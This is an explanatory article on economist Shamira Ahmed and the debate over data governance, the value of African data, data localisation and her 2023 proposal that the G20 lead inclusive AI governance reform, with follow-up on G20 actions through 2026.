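# Shamira Ahmed on data governance and AI rules for the Global South

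## Who Shamira Ahmed is and what the debate is about

Shamira Ahmed is an economist who founded and runs the Data Economy Policy Hub (DepHUB), a think tank in South Africa. She writes about data governance and the rules for artificial intelligence, with a focus on African countries. She asks who gains from the data that Africans produce, who makes the rules, and how those rules could include poorer countries. Her work includes a 2023 policy brief for the G20 on reforming AI governance, a 2024 essay on "white saviour" thinking and a 2024 article on elections. She also co-wrote the AU Data Policy Framework, the African Union's guidance to its member states on building and regulating a data economy.

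### Career

Ahmed came to data and AI governance through work on trade and pricing. She was an assistant director at South Africa's Department of Trade and Industry and took a master's degree in international and development economics in Australia, according to her Research ICT Africa staff profile, *Shamira Ahmed*. In February 2020 she joined Research ICT Africa, which studies digital policy in Africa, as a senior researcher. Her role covered market, competition and pricing analysis, and projects on the platform economy, digital work, online trade and the taxation of digital goods, according to the organization's notice, *Welcoming Shamira Ahmed* (2020).

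By September 2023 she was running DepHUB. In her first-person World Science Forum biography, *Ms Shamira Ahmed*, she lists DepHUB's fields as economic regulation for the digital economy, AI policy for sustainable development, digital development research and "data justice", which roughly means fairness in how data represent and affect people. She also founded Artificial Intelligence for Circularity Exchange, a platform for debating whether AI can help African economies reuse materials and cut waste.

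Her biographies describe DepHUB as the first think tank of its kind, but their wording differs. *Policy Leader Fellows 2023-24*, a brochure from the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, calls it the first independent think tank "founded by an indigenous African woman in South Africa". The World Science Forum biography has "a black woman" instead and adds a list of specialisms, which makes the claim much narrower. Such biographies are usually supplied by their subjects, and these offer no evidence for the claim, so it is best treated as DepHUB's description of itself.

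The Florence fellowship ran from 1 September 2023 to 30 June 2024. Ahmed planned to work on data governance among many states, focusing on the digital trade rules of the African Continental Free Trade Area, the agreement meant to join African markets. LAS Art Foundation's *Shamira Ahmed*, a later biography, calls her a 2024 Policy Leader Fellow and describes the topic more broadly, as internet governance across borders, the geopolitics of digital technology and digital inequality.

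That biography also credits her with contributions to two reports besides the African Union framework. One is *Towards Real Diversity and Gender Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. The other is a 2025 brief on human rights and the governance of quantum technologies for UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Institutional reports with several authors are weak evidence of any one author's views, so her own articles are a better guide to hers.

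She also chairs the civil society and academic advisory group of the Digital for Development Hub, a European Union initiative. According to her OECD speaker profile, *Shamira Ahmed*, she has served on working groups at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, the engineering association IEEE and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. She writes about who gets to take part in policy discussions, and she often takes part in them herself.

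### The Centre for International Governance Innovation

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Canada, founded in 2001, is one of the places where this debate goes on. Its supporters have included the governments of Canada and Ontario and its founder, Jim Balsillie, according to ReliefWeb's *Centre for International Governance Innovation*. Balsillie made his fortune at the company behind the BlackBerry phone. CIGI also receives project money. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, a public register, lists a 2025–26 grant from the defence ministry under a programme for research and public debate on security.

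CIGI publishes numbered papers, policy briefs, special reports and series of short essays. The African Studies Association's *Centre for International Governance Innovation* describes them as peer-reviewed research, foresight and analysis on data and new technologies, including AI. CIGI does not use these publications to take a collective position. The special report *Negotiating Africa’s Digital Partnerships amid Geopolitical Competition* (2024), for example, carries the usual notice that the opinions are the author's and not necessarily those of CIGI or its board.

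### Data governance and the terms around it

Data governance has no internationally accepted definition. Aaronson (2024), in *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, a CIGI essay, sets two official versions side by side. The United Nations version is broad: "a systemic and multi-dimensional approach to setting policies and regulations", plus leadership to coordinate institutions, support for a "data ecosystem" and better data management. The World Bank breaks the work into four tasks:

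- planning a strategy
- developing rules and standards
- creating ways to secure compliance and enforce the rules
- producing the evidence needed to learn and to meet new problems

Both versions describe what a competent administration does, but leave open who should benefit most. Most of the debate about the Global South is over that question. Data governance here means the laws, standards and institutions that determine who may collect, use, share and profit from data. It includes, for example, a consent rule for medical records and the regulator that can fine a hospital for breaking it.

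Passing data laws is easier than enforcing them. Aaronson reports on a survey of 68 countries and the European Union between 2019 and 2022, which found that most protected particular kinds of data, such as personal data or intellectual property, but that the institutions to enforce those protections were at an early stage. *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa* (Okolo, 2024) counts only 36 of the African Union's 55 member states with data protection regulations.

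A cross-border data flow is any movement of data from one country to another, such as when a shop in Nairobi takes a card payment that a server in Ireland processes. Most data still cross borders freely. The United States began pressing for shared rules in 1997, and the principles that followed became part of trade agreements, which generally commit the parties to let data move, with exceptions for privacy, national security and public morals. In November 2023 the United States stopped supporting some of the provisions it had long promoted, because it wanted more room to regulate its own large technology companies. About 90 members of the World Trade Organization kept negotiating, and in July 2024 they reached what they called a "stabilized text". According to Aaronson, it had no binding language on the free flow of data and nothing on AI.

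Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside a country. Governments usually defend it as a way to keep data within reach of their courts and regulators, or to create demand for local data centres. Critics say it raises costs and cuts small markets off from services that depend on scale.

Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to decide how data and digital systems within its reach are run. Localisation is one imperfect tool for achieving it. If a foreign company owns the local data centre, the chips and the software, the state may gain little beyond legal authority over the building.

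Aaronson warns that without shared international rules, AI developers will find it harder to build accurate, complete and representative data sets. Africans have an interest in such data sets, because a system trained on few African examples is likely to serve them badly. But they also have an interest in not giving their data away for nothing. African governments therefore face a trade-off, since a strict localisation law helps them avoid giving data away but may make data sets less representative.

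"Global South" is a loose name for the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The term is more political than geographical, and it usually includes countries with bargaining power as different as India's and Malawi's. Some writers prefer "Global Majority", which stresses that the peoples of these regions make up most of the world's population.

### Why data are unlike oil or minerals

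Economists call data non-rival because many people can use it at once. A phone company can keep its records of how people move around Lagos, sell a copy to a bank and give another to the city's transport planners, and all three can use them at the same time. This is an important difference from oil, since a barrel can be burned only once. People often compare the two, and the comparison has an obvious appeal in Africa, which has a long history of exporting raw materials.

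When data leave a country, the country may still have a copy, but it may lose control over who else gets one and any share of what others build with the data. The holder of a data set can still keep others out through secrecy or contracts, and much of the data's commercial value comes from this exclusion.

The other difference between data and oil is where their value comes from. Crude oil has a market price before anyone refines it, but a single record of one phone passing one mast is worth close to nothing. If someone combines that record with millions of others and a road map, and has the means to store and process them and people who know what to look for, the result might be a traffic forecast that a delivery firm will pay for. Data value, the economic or social benefit that someone obtains from data, depends on who uses the data and how.

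This favours whoever is already ahead. Aaronson describes a loop in which firms with more computing power are better placed to extract and use data, firms with more data are more likely to create new products, and those products bring in more data and market power. She applies the same logic to countries. Drawing on work by US Federal Trade Commission staff, she estimates that about 20 firms, in a few advanced economies in Asia, Europe and North America, have the infrastructure, capital and data to build large language models, the systems behind chatbots. That count is from 2023 and newer developers have since entered the field, but the entry costs it reflects largely remain.

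A government that wants a fair price for its country's data also has trouble working out what that price is, because researchers and officials know little about the supply, demand or value of most of the data. Mining ministries can weigh ore at the port and charge a royalty by the tonne. To do the same for data, a government would need to measure how much each data set adds to a finished product. When a language model is trained partly on text scraped from all over the web, outsiders cannot easily tell even whether the sample is representative.

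### Africa's share of users, data centres and AI computing power

If the value of data depends on who can process them, Africa's digital infrastructure matters as much as its laws. The figures below come from different counts and sometimes differ, but they all support the same conclusion.

Internet use comes first, because people who are offline leave few digital traces. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimated in *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) that 36 per cent of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74 per cent worldwide. ITU counts the Arab States, including Egypt and Morocco, as a separate region, at 70 per cent, so the African figure mostly describes sub-Saharan Africa. For 2026, ITU (2026) estimates 76 per cent worldwide, 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent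 in low-income ones. The 2025 edition gave 23 per cent for low-income countries, but ITU revises its earlier figures every year, so new users are unlikely to account for the whole increase.

The mobile operators' association GSMA covers the whole continent and uses a stricter test. Its 2026 index finds that mobile broadband reaches 92 per cent of Africans, but only 28 per cent use mobile internet on a device of their own, according to allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026). In the rest of the world, 66 per cent do, according to Camara, in *Fracture numérique*. GSMA blames the gap between coverage and use in Africa on the cost of devices, weak digital skills and a shortage of relevant local content. The price of data also contributes. ITU finds that a basic mobile data plan in the least developed countries costs a median of 6.1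 per cent of income per head, three times the usual affordability target.

The gap is far wider in data centres. Africa has 360 megawatts in operation, or 0.6 per cent of world capacity, according to the Africa Data Centres Association's 2026 report, as covered by ITWeb. The industry measures data centres by the electricity their computers can draw. *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (Okonji, 2026) reports a higher count of 500 to 600 megawatts from Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics, but even 600 megawatts would bring Africa's share to only about 1 per cent. The association expects Africa's capacity to triple by 2030 but its share to stay the same because other regions are building faster, according to *Africa on Track to Triple Its Data Center Capacity by 2030* (Radio Algérie, 2026).

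Africa has an even smaller share of the specialised chips that AI needs. Zibi's 2026 estimate, in The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap*, is that Africa hosts about 0.2 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Since the continent has some 18 per cent of the world's people, its AI computing power per head would be roughly one-ninetieth of the world average. This is one analyst's figure, and nobody has a full inventory of AI chips.

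African firms can rent computing power abroad, which could make location matter less, but Zibi also estimates that Africa accounts for around 0.3 per cent of public cloud use. Firms that rent also depend on terms set by the provider. In 2025 the Oxford researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu checked the customer websites of nine leading cloud providers and found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries. US companies ran 87 of these sites, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. The method would miss privately held machines, so AI computing is probably a little more widespread than these figures show.

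Electricity may limit how fast any of this changes. Africa generates 3 per cent of the world's electricity, and some 600 million people there have no power. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, doubts that the supply can reliably power large AI systems. The World Economic Forum is more hopeful, saying that data centres have not yet overwhelmed African grids and that there is still time to adapt them.

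### Where the rules are made

Four bodies come up again and again in this debate, and they differ most in who has a seat.

- **The African Union** has 55 member states, all of them African. Its data framework is guidance, which each state must turn into law for itself.
- **The G20** consists of 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. South Africa is the only African country with a membership of its own.
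- **The OECD**, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, has 38 members, most of them rich and none of them African. Its principles on data flows nonetheless shaped trade agreements well beyond its membership.
- **The United Nations** has 193 member states, every African country among them. Through UNESCO, governments agreed on a text on AI ethics in 2021, which binds no one.

Besides membership, the debate concerns power asymmetry, a lasting gap in money, infrastructure, expertise or votes that lets one party set terms for another. African states have the votes at the United Nations but mostly lack the other three. African participants quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) called inclusion "not optional but existential" and named as obstacles scarce computing power, talent that gathers elsewhere and the thin presence of African languages in AI.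 Membership doesn't directly provide computing power, talent or better language coverage, but it gives a government somewhere to bargain for them if the strongest states want to bargain. In 2024, Aaronson judged that China, India and the United States were more interested in keeping their freedom to act.

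## How the value of African data is created and who captures it

Searches by name, topic and organisation found no CIGI publication by Ahmed, though one may exist. The main policy text linked to her on who gains from African data is the African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022). How much she contributed to it is unclear. LAS Art Foundation credits her with a contribution, but the framework's acknowledgements do not name her. They thank Research ICT Africa, which she had joined in 2020, for financial and technical support.

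Ahmed was working on some of the same topics at the time. Africa Portal, an online library of African research, lists her 2020 paper on digital taxation with Alison Gillwald and her 2021 article on social media taxes with two other colleagues. But officials and experts from many organisations commented on the framework before African governments endorsed it in February 2022, so its positions are the African Union's and may not be hers.

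### How data gain value

The African Union cites M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service, as an example of how combining records creates value. Lenders have used large numbers of M-Pesa payment records to build credit profiles of small farmers, who typically cannot borrow from a bank.

The farmer gets a loan and the lender earns interest. How they split the gain depends partly on whether the farmer can take the payment record to a rival lender. The African Union therefore supports data portability, the right to obtain one's own data in a usable format and reuse it elsewhere, although it concedes that its benefits are not yet certain.

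Some of the value of data never shows up as income. If a health ministry uses clinic records to decide where to send nurses, patients benefit but nobody sells anything. The African Union counts this benefit as part of that value, and wants governments to publish more of their data so that others can create such value.

The framework also describes data as a public good, which in economics means something that is non-rival and hard to keep anyone from using. Data are non-rival, but whoever collects them usually starts with sole access, because data on a company's own servers are closed to everyone else by default. The African Union knows that firms restrict access through technology and law, but it regards these barriers as additions to something naturally open. Governments have to make firms share data, rather than mainly stop them from closing it off, and this takes a regulator with legal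 powers and enough staff.

Few of the largest firms that hold such data are African. Citing a 2022 report, a brief for T20 Brasil, the think tank network that advised the G20 in 2024, estimates that the United States and China account for over 90 per cent of the market value of the 70 largest digital platforms, and Africa and Latin America together for 1 per cent. Market value reflects the profits investors expect rather than the worth of the data, but the gap is so wide that better figures would not change the conclusion much.

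In the CIGI paper *Assessing Digitalization and Data Governance Issues in Africa*, Ademuyiwa and Adeniran (2020) explain why the gap may not close by itself. A large platform can serve one more customer at almost no cost, and each new user makes it more attractive to others. Ademuyiwa and Adeniran warn that the Global South could end up supplying data and importing the products others make from it. They doubt that digital firms will build supply chains as varied as those of industrial firms, which moved production to poorer countries in search of lower costs and spread some of the benefits.

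AI has created some supply chains that reach Africa, but the work there is badly paid. CIPESA's *Labour and Digital Rights in Africa* (2023), a brief from a digital policy organisation that works in eastern and southern Africa, describes Kenyan workers who prepare data for AI systems for meagre wages, are exposed to traumatic content and receive inadequate psychological support. Their labour helps make the data valuable, so a fair division of the proceeds would have to include them as well as the people the data describe.

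CIPESA calls its alternative "just data value creation" and links the term to a paper from Ahmed's think tank, DepHUB. The term means generating value from data while sharing the benefits fairly, avoiding bias and addressing social and economic disparities. This goal is hard to object to, but it does not specify how much a company should pay a ministry, a worker or a patient.

### Why nobody knows what the data are worth

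Anyone who wants to share the value of data fairly has to measure it first. Bob Fay, a senior fellow at CIGI and formerly its managing director for the digital economy, writes in *To Unleash the True Value of Data, We Need Better Governance* (2024) that methods of valuing data exist but no ideal or agreed one has emerged. The main reason he gives is that the value of data depends on their use in a particular context.

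In the same month, CIGI's *The Role Of Governance In Unleashing Value Of Data* (2024), the introduction to a series of essays, reported that the value of data was still missing from national and corporate balance sheets, despite some progress by statisticians. This makes it easy to give data away. A health ministry's accounts would show a loss if it handed a foreign company a hospital building, but not if it handed over ten years of patient records.

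The African Union mentions that a valuation could start from what organisations charge for data or from what it costs to collect, maintain and publish them. Those costs may be far lower than what the data are worth to a buyer. Prices are useful only where many buyers and sellers trade openly, and most data deals are private. Fay suggests that organised data markets could help to reveal values, and points to local exchanges in China that trade data sets for AI. He adds that such markets need clear rules, for example on where the data came from. They also need competition, because prices in a market with one large buyer mostly reflect what that buyer is willing to offer.

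In its brief, T20 Brasil asks governments to balance the commercial value of data with its value to society when they allocate resources. For a data set that helps doctors detect tuberculosis, that would mean counting the patients who recover as well as the software sales. This measures public benefit better, but it gives a ministry little help in negotiating a fee with the software company, which does not receive most of that benefit.

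Fay points out that governance also affects the value of data. If a law limits patient records to medical research, they are worth less to an insurer, but patients may be more willing to share them. A government therefore cannot simply value its data first and choose the rules afterwards. Economists are still working on the problem. A June 2026 session for alumni of Data Stewards (2026), a training network, covered a new paper, *The Missing Value of Data*.

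### An invented example: X-rays and a foreign company

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the terms of a deal matter. Suppose a health ministry holds five million chest X-rays, each with a doctor's diagnosis. A foreign company wants to use them to train a model that detects tuberculosis, and to sell the model around the world for five years. The company will earn $400 million in revenue if the model does well and $20 million if it does badly.

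Under localisation alone, the company must by law store and process the X-rays inside the country but does not have to pay for them. It spends $4 million at a local data centre. Of this, $3 million goes abroad for chips, software and the foreign owner's profit, and $1 million stays in the country through wages, electricity and taxes. Under a licence, the ministry charges the company a flat $10 million, while under a revenue share it takes 5 per cent of the model's revenue.

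| What the country receives | Model does well | Model does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation alone | $1 million | $1 million |
| Licence fee | $10 million | $10 million |
| Revenue share | $20 million | $1 million |

Localisation brings in little because it determines where the company works on the data but doesn't make the company pay for it. The revenue share brings in more than the licence fee only if the model earns more than $200 million. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the share is worth $10.5 million on average, slightly more than the fee, but the ministry takes on the risk that the model fails.

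The revenue share also depends on the company's accounts. Suppose the company sells the model inside a larger package of hospital software and attributes only $100 million of the $400 million to the model. The ministry's payment falls from $20 million to $5 million, half of what the licence would have brought in. African tax authorities already have this problem. The African Union reports that global platforms are unwilling to share the transaction data needed to tax them. A ministry that wants a revenue share needs the right to inspect the company's books, and it needs accountants who can do so.

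The country is also a customer. If its hospitals pay $2 million a year for the model, they spend $10 million over the five years, which cancels out the licence fee. Under localisation alone, the country would end up $9 million behind. Its patients would still get earlier diagnoses, which could be worth more than any sum in the table. A ministry might therefore do better to bargain for free use of the model than for cash.

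The fee the ministry can demand depends on the company's alternatives. If a neighbouring country offers similar X-rays for $3 million, a fee of $10 million is unrealistic unless the two governments negotiate together. But because data are non-rival, the ministry can license the same X-rays to several companies. Each may pay less if its competitors have them too.

The ministry also needs a legal claim. The South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, cites the AI company Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which a US judge approved in July 2026. Copyright gave the rights holders grounds to sue. With X-rays, it may be unclear whether patients, hospitals or the ministry can demand payment. The African Union wants its members to clear up such questions of ownership and custody in law.

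### What the African Union asks governments to do

Member states have very different resources, so the African Union expects them to carry out the framework gradually. Its main requests are:

- pass a law on personal data and set up an independent, properly funded authority to enforce it
- sort data by type and sensitivity, so that weather records and medical files do not fall under the same rules
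- publish government data in open formats that researchers and firms can reuse
- coordinate competition, trade and tax policy, within countries and across the continent
- ratify the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data

Tax policy most directly affects who captures the value. The African Union argues that users in Africa contribute significantly to the profits of global platforms, but that African governments have no workable way to tax those profits. International tax rules have traditionally depended on physical presence, but a platform may have only a small support office in a country where it has millions of users.

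Some governments responded by taxing the use of services such as WhatsApp and Facebook. The African Union criticises these taxes because users end up paying them, which slows the spread of internet access and restricts free speech. Meanwhile, the platforms still pay little local tax. The African Union prefers common African rules in line with international ones. It also proposes a public data fund, through which governments and private firms would pay for the infrastructure needed to obtain transaction data. Governments could use this data to assess taxes and then keep it as a shared regional resource.

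More African countries now have data protection laws, though the counts come from different sources. Ademuyiwa and Adeniran give about eight countries in 2012 and 26 in 2019. The African Union counted 32 in its 2022 framework, and Okolo counted 36 in 2024. The 2014 Malabo Convention came into force in June 2023, after it reached the required 15 ratifications. The African Union (2023) added guidelines on data and digital trade that September.

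The number of laws is a poor measure of how well they work. Ademuyiwa and Adeniran compared 20 African laws with the European Union's data protection regulation and found that most covered the main principles, such as consent, but many left out portability. Only Kenya and Mauritius required companies to assess the impact of high-risk processing. In many countries, ministers could revise regulations, grant exemptions or review penalties, which left the regulator open to political pressure. Their review came before the framework, so it cannot show whether the framework has helped.

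The more recent evidence is not encouraging. Musoni, Karkare and Teevan, in *Cross-border data flows in Africa*, find that governments often put national agendas ahead of the continental vision and apply the African Union's digital policies inconsistently. African officials at the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africa's Digital Future* (2025) were still discussing how to put policy into practice.

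### Whether keeping data at home gives a country control

Many African governments have tried to gain control of data by keeping it inside their borders. Nigeria defends its localisation policy as a way to improve its trade balance in information technology, while South Africa regards data as a strategic national resource. Soulé (2024), in *Digital Sovereignty in Africa*, a CIGI policy brief, warns African governments not to confuse localisation with digital sovereignty.

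Senegal is Soulé's main example. In 2021 the government moved its data and digital platforms from servers abroad to a data centre that the Chinese company Huawei had built and a Chinese loan had financed. The head of Senegal's digital agency said the centre would "definitively resolve the issue of its digital sovereignty". Soulé doubts this because the country still relies on foreign technology and finance. She cites a 2018 investigation by the French newspaper Le Monde, which reported that confidential data was being sent to Shanghai every night from the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters in Addis Ababa.

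American suppliers are a concern as well as Chinese ones. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data from American companies for national security reasons, wherever the companies store them. If Ghana required an American cloud provider to keep government files in Accra, US authorities could still demand them. Soulé also points out that localisation can strengthen governments against their own citizens, and questions whether civil society groups can prevent abuses.

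Cost is a further obstacle. Full localisation would need far more data centres, as well as reliable electricity and fast connections, which many countries lack. In 2021 a Nigerian newspaper reported that 70 per cent of the country's government agencies hosted their data abroad. Soulé concludes that full localisation may be unattainable, but she supports localising sensitive government data such as electoral records, provided that countries build the skills to manage them. She also wants the African Union to spend more on training, because foreign donors who pay for it often set the priorities.

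The African Union takes a similar view. It wants governments to weigh the costs and benefits of localisation for each type of data and to consider the risks to human rights. It also rejects the assumption that data are safer when stored within the country. Security depends mainly on rules and measures such as encryption and access controls, and storing all data in one country with no copy elsewhere can leave them more exposed to attack.

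The framework compares three ways to govern personal data that cross borders. The United States allows open transfers, which suit digital trade but leave people with weak rights. The European Union allows transfers that meet set conditions, which protects people better but makes compliance more expensive. China and Russia require government approval and local storage, which gives the state more control but restricts trade. The African Union leaves the choice to its members. It assumes that under all three approaches a country needs skilled people and working institutions to create value from its data, so keeping the data within its borders would not make up for a lack of them.

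Supporters of free data flows think localisation does more harm than this suggests. Musoni and colleagues argue that Africa needs cross-border data sharing to make its free trade area work and to develop AI. For example, ten countries together may have enough records of a rare disease to train a useful model when a small country alone does not. The Tony Blair Institute cites a 2021 estimate by the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, that a one-point rise in a country's score for data restrictions could, over five years, cut its trade output by 7 per cent, slow its productivity by 2.9 per cent and raise prices in data-reliant industries by 1.5 per cent.

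These effects are large, but the score measures a country's overall restrictiveness, so the estimate cannot show the economic cost of a narrow rule on electoral records. It also does not show who would gain from the extra trade. In the X-ray example, a free transfer to the company might well increase trade and productivity while the ministry received nothing.

An article from the United Nations University argues the opposite, that countries which control their own data set their own development agenda and "capture the returns from their own resources". This may reverse cause and effect, since rich countries with strong institutions can more easily control their data and profit from them. The evidence is better for narrow localisation rules than for broad ones, and a government that wants a share of the proceeds still has to negotiate a price.

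### The United Nations working group on data governance

African governments would find that negotiation easier if countries agreed on some common terms. Fay thinks existing trade agreements are inadequate for this because they leave a lot of room for interpretation, may reflect power imbalances between signatories, and can affect countries that never signed. He thinks new international institutions may be necessary but would be hard to create in the current political climate.

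In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, United Nations member states asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which UNCTAD supports, to set up a working group on data governance. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups take part. Their task is to look for common principles and ways to make national and regional systems work together.

The compact asked the group to report to the General Assembly no later than the session that opened in September 2026. It lists sharing the benefits of data and safe data flows across borders among the subjects that the recommendations may cover. Such recommendations do not bind governments or companies, so even if the group endorsed benefit-sharing, a health ministry would need a national law or a contract to make a company pay for the ministry's X-rays.

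## The proposal that the G20 lead reform of AI governance

African governments would negotiate over data from a stronger position if they helped write the international rules. Ahmed, Tobing and Soliman (2023), in *Why the G20 Should Lead Multilateral Reform for Inclusive Responsible AI Governance*, asked the G20 to set up a committee on AI and data in which poorer countries would help write those rules. They wrote the brief for the T20, the G20's think tank network, during India's presidency. Dio Herdiawan Tobing was then head of public policy for Asia at the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on their social and environmental record. Mohammed Soliman directed a technology programme at the Middle East Institute in Washington.

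### The diagnosis

Ahmed and colleagues think AI could help poorer countries "leapfrog", or skip stages of development that rich countries went through, much as many Africans got a mobile phone without having a landline. But they expect most of the gains to go to countries that already have infrastructure, internet users and investors, while countries that depend mainly on labour and natural resources fall further behind. They also think irresponsible use of AI could do more harm in the Global South because it would add to existing inequalities. They give no figures for the gains or the harms.

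They see two main problems with how countries govern AI. The first is that China, the European Union and the United States, which they call the "AI Big Three", each try to spread their own technical standards and values abroad. Other countries face a patchwork of rules that nobody designed for their needs. The EU is on this list more because of its regulations than its computing power.

The second problem is that experts from the Global South have little influence in the international bodies that discuss AI. Ahmed and colleagues list these bodies' strengths and weaknesses. For example, the OECD does strong research, but its members are mostly rich countries, while the United Nations has worldwide legitimacy but cannot enforce its agreements. Ahmed and colleagues warn that policies that suit Western countries may work badly elsewhere.

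### Why they chose the G20

Ahmed and colleagues choose the G20 mainly for its record of reaching agreement despite tensions between its members. In a footnote, they cite as examples the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, and a joint project with the OECD against tax avoidance by multinational companies. The G20 also includes the major economies and adopted principles for AI in 2019, although Ahmed and colleagues object that these principles pay little attention to who gains from AI and who has power over it.

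These examples are weaker support than they seem, because rich countries had their own reasons to act on both. The 2008 financial crisis had hit their banks, and tax avoidance was costing them revenue. A committee that gave poorer countries more say over AI would take influence away from the AI Big Three, all of which are G20 members and would have to consent. Ahmed and colleagues do not explain why the three would agree to this.

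They also do not fully explain why the G20 would do better than the United Nations. They concede that the G20 has "limited ability to enforce policies across member states", and they find nearly the same weakness in the UN, where every African country has a seat. The best remaining argument for the G20 is that a small group of large economies might agree faster and could pay for what it decides.

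Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach had already proposed such a committee in *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a T20 brief for Saudi Arabia's G20 presidency in 2020. According to their abstract on the Global Solutions Initiative website, the G20 would first have to become a more formal institution so that other countries could trust it with such a role, a condition the 2023 brief leaves out. They suggested starting with an informal forum. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, and its agenda changes with the presidency every year.

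### The recommendations

Most of the work would fall to the new body, a Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence and Data. Ahmed and colleagues want the G20 to:

- give seats on the committee to Global South countries outside the G20 and to regional organisations, namely the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the South American trade bloc Mercosur
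- set up a Global South Working Group under the committee, to provide technical help, fund research partnerships and offer scholarships
- create a Global AI Knowledge Hub, where experts and citizens from all regions would share research and policy advice
- coordinate AI and data policy across sectors, with flexible regulation, common data standards and finance for digital infrastructure in poorer countries
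- work with the World Bank, the OECD and the United Nations to avoid duplication, and promote the transfer of technology to the Global South

They call the thinking behind these proposals "decolonial-informed", meaning that it should correct imbalances of power and take the expertise of the Global South seriously. They therefore want countries outside the G20 to be present when the committee is created and when it drafts technical standards.

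The plan is weakest on funding. Ahmed and colleagues name no sum, funder or formula for dividing the cost, even though scholarships, research grants and digital infrastructure are all expensive. They also do not say how large the committee would be, how it would vote or when it should start work.

They want the committee to build on two ideas about data that may conflict. "Data free flow with trust", which Japan promoted as G20 chair in 2019, means letting data cross borders with safeguards for privacy and security. "Just data value creation", for which they cite a May 2023 essay by Ahmed, means sharing the benefits of data fairly, an idea CIPESA later took up. As the X-ray example showed, a safe transfer can still earn the country nothing. The committee would have to decide whether to make payment a condition of the transfer, a question the brief leaves open.

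### Whether the G20 suits the task

When Ahmed and colleagues wrote, South Africa was the only African member of the G20. According to the Africa Policy Research Institute's *Symbolism to Transformation*, Africa's relationship with the group had produced nothing significant since 1999, and critics complained that the G20 treated the continent as a "ward" rather than an equal partner. The brief proposes letting non-members join the committee, which is practical because the G20 would not have to change its own membership. However, the G20's leaders would still make the final decisions, without most of the committee's African countries present.

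A seat for a regional organisation has limits too. The African Union has to speak for member states with different interests, and Africa produces barely 4 per cent of the world's economic output. The Institute for Security Studies reports that some European analysts worry the African Union could lend legitimacy to rich countries' dominance without changing what the G20 decides.

The G20 works by consensus, so a single member can in principle block a decision, but members have found ways around this. After the 2024 summit in Rio de Janeiro, the first that the African Union attended as a member, the Institute for Security Studies observed that the group seemed to have moved to "sufficient consensus". At the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, leaders adopted their declaration at the start of the meeting, before Argentina could reject it, according to the institute's *On Paper, It Was Africa's G20*.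 These methods are fragile, and the brief has no rule for what happens when members disagree.

G20 declarations are also not binding. Stan (2026) argues in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that they still matter because governments cite the agreed language when they act at home. That helps the Global South only if the language serves its interests, and a member that wants less regulation can use the same method.

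### What the G20 did from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, less than three months after the brief came out, the G20 admitted the African Union as a permanent member, as UN News' *UN welcomes G20 leaders’ declaration in New Delhi* (2023) reported. The brief was probably not the reason, since the US president had publicly backed the idea the previous December. Ahmed and colleagues had asked only for the African Union to have a seat on their proposed committee. At the same summit, leaders promised "further discussions on international governance for AI", as quoted in the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024), but they did not create a committee.

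Brazil held the G20 presidency in 2024 and put AI for inclusive development and lower inequality on the agenda of the group's digital economy ministers, who met in Maceió that September. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #71 Advancing Rights-Respecting AI Governance and Digital Inclusion* (2025) records a June 2025 session at which Eugenio Garcia, a Brazilian diplomat, said Brazil had shared its experience with a South African delegation so that the next presidency could continue its work. The moderator, Ahmed's former co-author Alison Gillwald, said Global Majority countries were still often excluded from meaningful participation in AI policy.

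South Africa came closest to what the brief had recommended. It set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation, and worked with the African Union on an AI for Africa Initiative to improve access to computing power, training and representative data sets. The chair's statement, the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), also records that UNESCO set up a facility to help countries with AI policy. An annex mentions discussions that encouraged but did not require technology companies to contribute to national AI development in places "where they extract data value", which is close to Ahmed's concern with who gains from African data.

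G20 leaders endorsed much of this in their Johannesburg declaration of November 2025. They welcomed the AI for Africa Initiative as a "voluntary platform" and encouraged voluntary contributions of money and expertise, but the section on AI includes no amounts and doesn't make the task force permanent. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, boycotted the summit.

The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025 and dropped most of South Africa's agenda. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Has the AU successfully taken Africa’s G20 baton from South Africa?* (2026), South Africa had held about 130 official meetings, 25 of them at a high ministerial level, while the American programme had four ministerial meetings before the leaders' summit. Because the United States also excluded South Africa from the year's meetings, only the African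 Union represented the continent. It held a retreat in April to prepare a common position but does not seem to have published the result.

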